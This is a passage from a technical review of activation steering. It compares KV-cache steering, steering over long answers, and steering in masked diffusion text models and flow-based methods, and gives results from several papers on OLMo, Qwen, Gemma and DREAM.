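If 128 steered positions together get 40% of the attention and the last prompt token gets 2%, an edit to that token alone needs 20 times the strength. On OLMo 3 7B, this prediction matched the attention output better than the other strengths the researchers tried. It covers only one attention layer and does not predict damage, so they still chose their strengths by tuning.

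Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, edit the cache directly after the model has read the prompt, then let the model write without further steering. To one token's keys and values in every layer, they add the average difference between prompts whose worked examples include reasoning and prompts whose examples don't. Over six models and four benchmarks, accuracy was higher than with ordinary activation steering in 19 of 24 comparisons, by about one point on average. Answers from Llama-3.1-8B grew from 156 to 297 tokens, so a single edit can change the form of a fairly long answer.

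They argue that the effects of steering every token compound over layers and tokens, and that editing the cache once avoids this. The accuracy comparison doesn't test this argument, because the two methods also change different layers and quantities.

Keys are more sensitive to edits than values because a shift in a key changes the exponent in a_j. On Llama-3.2-1B, Belitsky and colleagues got the best results with a strength of about 0.3 for keys and 6 for values. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) reports that coherence fell to 27% when it edited both keys and values at a strength of 1, and it then edited values alone. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) instead trains vectors for a few prompt tokens, and these vectors act mainly through the cache.

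The text encoder's output is the closest equivalent to this cache in an image model. A single edit to that output lasts for the whole run, unlike an edit to the text stream inside FLUX.1.

### Whether the effect or the damage grows with length

*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) measured the effect of steering at different points in long answers. The method shortens the reasoning of Qwen3-1.7B by adding a vector as long as the hidden state at paragraph breaks, where the model often begins another check with a word such as "Wait". Without steering, 42% of the sixth to tenth paragraphs and 47% of the 31st to 50th began with a marker of doubt. With steering, no more than 0.5% did at any stage, while a random vector of the same length changed little. The effect didn't fade as the answers went on. The test can't show whether it grew, because almost no markers were left to remove, but repetition and paragraph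 length showed no sign of increasing damage.

To separate steering's effect through the cache from its effect through the written tokens, Vitenko ran 789 steered answers (1.93 million tokens) through the model twice with the same tokens, once with steering and once without. Right after a steered break, the typical token was 793 times as probable with steering. Steering could affect the other tokens only through the cache. For those tokens, the median ratio of the probability with steering to the probability without it was 1.00, and 99.1% of ratios were between 0.8 and 1.2, so the cache carried almost none of the effect in this case. But the program steered only about 1% of the tokens, and did so about 70% of the way up the network, so the steered positions probably got little attention and few layers remained to pass the change on. Adding a vector to every token at an early layer could change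 the cache much more.

The damage from steering depends on how many tokens the program steers and which ones. Eshraghi and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B away from toxicity while it answered ordinary instructions. The table gives perplexity, which was 23.0 without steering.

| Share of tokens steered | Tokens chosen at random | Tokens furthest from the target |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25.6 | 23.1 |
| 50% | 30.2 | 24.5 |
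| 80% | 39.9 | 27.8 |
| 100% | 41.2 | 41.2 |

When tokens are chosen at random, perplexity rises roughly in proportion to the share steered, though the margins of error are wide. In the last column, steering the first 80% of tokens adds less than 5 points to perplexity, and steering the remaining 20% adds more than 13. Those last tokens already pointed towards the target, so much of the damage seems to come from pushing them too far, as the late pushes did when they carried the two-valued example past +1. For fear and sadness, a version that also tracks recent tokens got 89% to 92% of the full effect by steering about half of the tokens. All these figures are for the share of an answer's tokens that is steered, so they don't show whether steering at the same rate harms a long answer more than a short one.

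The strengths that researchers choose are weaker evidence, because they are the ranges used in experiments, not measured breaking points. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) used strengths of up to 50 for Gemma, both when steering only the last prompt token and when steering all output tokens. If damage simply added up over output tokens, the maximum for steering all of them should be far lower. But the maximum for steering all prompt tokens was only 5.

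Early steering doesn't always matter most in text. When Vitenko delayed the vector until 1,024 tokens into the answer, it still reduced the average length by 44%, compared with 49% when it started at the first paragraph break. The model can start another check at each paragraph break, so late steering can still change whether it does. Refusal is more like the layout of an image, which is set in the early denoising steps, because the first few words usually determine whether the model refuses.

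### The two cases point by point

The table adds masked diffusion language models, which share features with both of the others.

| | Token by token | Image diffusion and flow | Masked diffusion text |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the network computes a position | Once | At every step | At every pass |
| What carries a change forward | Written tokens and the cache | The sample state | The partly filled text |
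| Form of what passes on | Whole tokens, plus continuous keys and values | Continuous numbers | Whole tokens |
| Whether later steps can repair an error | Only by writing a correction | Yes, while enough steps remain | Usually not, once the sampler has fixed the token |
| What tells the network its progress | The token's position, but not the final length | The noise level | The share of masks left |

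Recomputing a position can change its features even after its token is final. *DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tracked sparse-autoencoder features while DREAM solved 800 maths problems. When the sampler filled in tokens by confidence, features in deep layers kept changing at positions whose tokens no longer changed. In a model with a cache, the hidden states at those positions stay the same.

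A token-by-token model lacks an image sampler's automatic repair. It has to detect a mistake and write a correction, and steering can interfere with that. Vitenko built the vector from a run in which one check caught an area of 624 where the problem gave 288. Steering removes useful checks like this one along with the needless ones, and it lowered accuracy on competition problems by 3 to 7 points.

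A steering schedule is harder to set for text because the final length isn't known in advance. Token 200 may be the middle of one answer and the end of another, whereas σ = 1 means the same amount of noise in every image from a given model. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) proposes a steering strength that decays with the number of tokens written. Zhu and Zhu compared linear decay, exponential decay and two adaptive rules with steering that stops after one or five tokens. The longer schedules sometimes gave more control but didn't consistently improve both control and accuracy. Text models do avoid one kind of drift, a mismatch between the state and its noise label, because they have no such label.

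### Tests on both kinds of model

Wang and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B and DREAM with sparse-autoencoder features over the same range of strengths. Both models continued neutral openings for 30 tokens. The researchers steered every position at each of DREAM's 30 denoising steps, so each position received the vector 30 times, compared with once in Qwen. The overall score in the table is the concept gain plus 0.3 times the relative fall in perplexity. The DREAM figures are for autoencoders trained on masked positions.

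| Layer | Concept gain, Qwen | Concept gain, DREAM | Overall, Qwen | Overall, DREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 14 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 23 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 27 | 0.03 | 0.29 | −0.02 | 0.29 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that steering during denoising often works better than single-pass steering. The overall scores support this for most layers, but DREAM's concept gain is larger than Qwen's only in the two deepest layers. In the first four layers, its concept gain is no larger, even though the steering vector is added 30 times as often at each position. This would be expected if each token depends directly on steering only in the pass that fixes it. DREAM still scores higher overall in those layers because it loses less fluency.

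More steps didn't strengthen the feature in their examples either. They steered DREAM with a feature for words such as "upper", "lower" and "limit". With 10 steps, the text repeated such terms four times. With 30 steps it mentioned a lower bound and an upper limit once each, and with 50 steps only an upper limit. The examples cover only one feature and one opening, but they show the opposite of what would happen if the effect simply accumulated over steps. One possible reason is that a 10-step run has to choose about three tokens per pass, which by itself makes text less fluent.

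The experiment doesn't establish that iteration caused DREAM's lead, because the two models also differ in training, in whether tokens can draw on later ones, and in their autoencoders, which may have found different features. In the same paper, Wang and colleagues also replaced each model's early hidden states with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction. Prediction error sometimes fell in DREAM but generally rose in Qwen. They measured this in a single pass, so repeated denoising can't explain the result. One of the models' other differences may make DREAM more tolerant of changes to its early layers, which would also help its fluency under steering.

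A better control would use a single diffusion model. Researchers could fix the order in which positions are filled, steer each position only in the pass that writes its token, and compare the result with steering every position in every pass. Training and architecture would be identical, and only the number of times each position is steered would differ.

Rodriguez and colleagues introduced activation transport in 2025 for both language and diffusion models. The sentiment tests on LLaDA and DREAM used this map to shift and rescale each hidden dimension. LinEAS, a 2025 successor, trains such maps for all layers together. The same map can steer the two kinds of model by different amounts. Suppose a value averages 0 without the concept and 1 with it, and has the same spread in both cases, so that the map adds 1. A token-by-token model applies the map once at each position. In a diffusion model,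 steering at earlier steps may already have raised the average to 0.6, and a map fitted to unsteered runs would then raise it to 1.6. To isolate the effect of iteration, a comparison would have to refit the map on steered runs or match the total change.

On language models, transport has no clear advantage over a difference-of-means vector. *Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) lists scores from AxBench, which rates concept, instruction following and fluency together from 0 to 2. At one layer of Gemma 2 2B, transport scored 0.144 and difference of means scored 0.178. The two methods were also about equal in the earlier sentiment tests on LLaDA, so in these tests at least, iterative denoising didn't change which method did better.

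### Several small moves inside one pass

Jin and colleagues also present their own method, FLAS, which uses a flow to steer an ordinary language model. When a forward pass reaches the chosen layer, a small trained network computes a velocity from the hidden states and a description of the concept. FLAS moves the hidden states a short way along this velocity, computes a new velocity from their new position, and moves them again. After three moves, the pass continues to the next layer.

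On concepts that were absent from training, steering with one move scored 0.837 on AxBench, two moves scored 0.970 and three scored 1.015. Ten moves scored 1.020, so moves after the third added little. Putting the concept in the prompt scored 0.762. Several moves help because the direction can change from one move to the next, which a single fixed vector doesn't allow.

This repetition differs from denoising because all three moves happen before the model writes the token, and no sampler turns the result into a new input between them. The layers above the steered one run once, after the last move, so they can't amplify or undo one move before the next. The results therefore support recomputing a direction as the hidden state changes, but they don't show how steering builds up over denoising steps. An image model could use both kinds of repetition by making three moves in each of 28 denoising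 steps.
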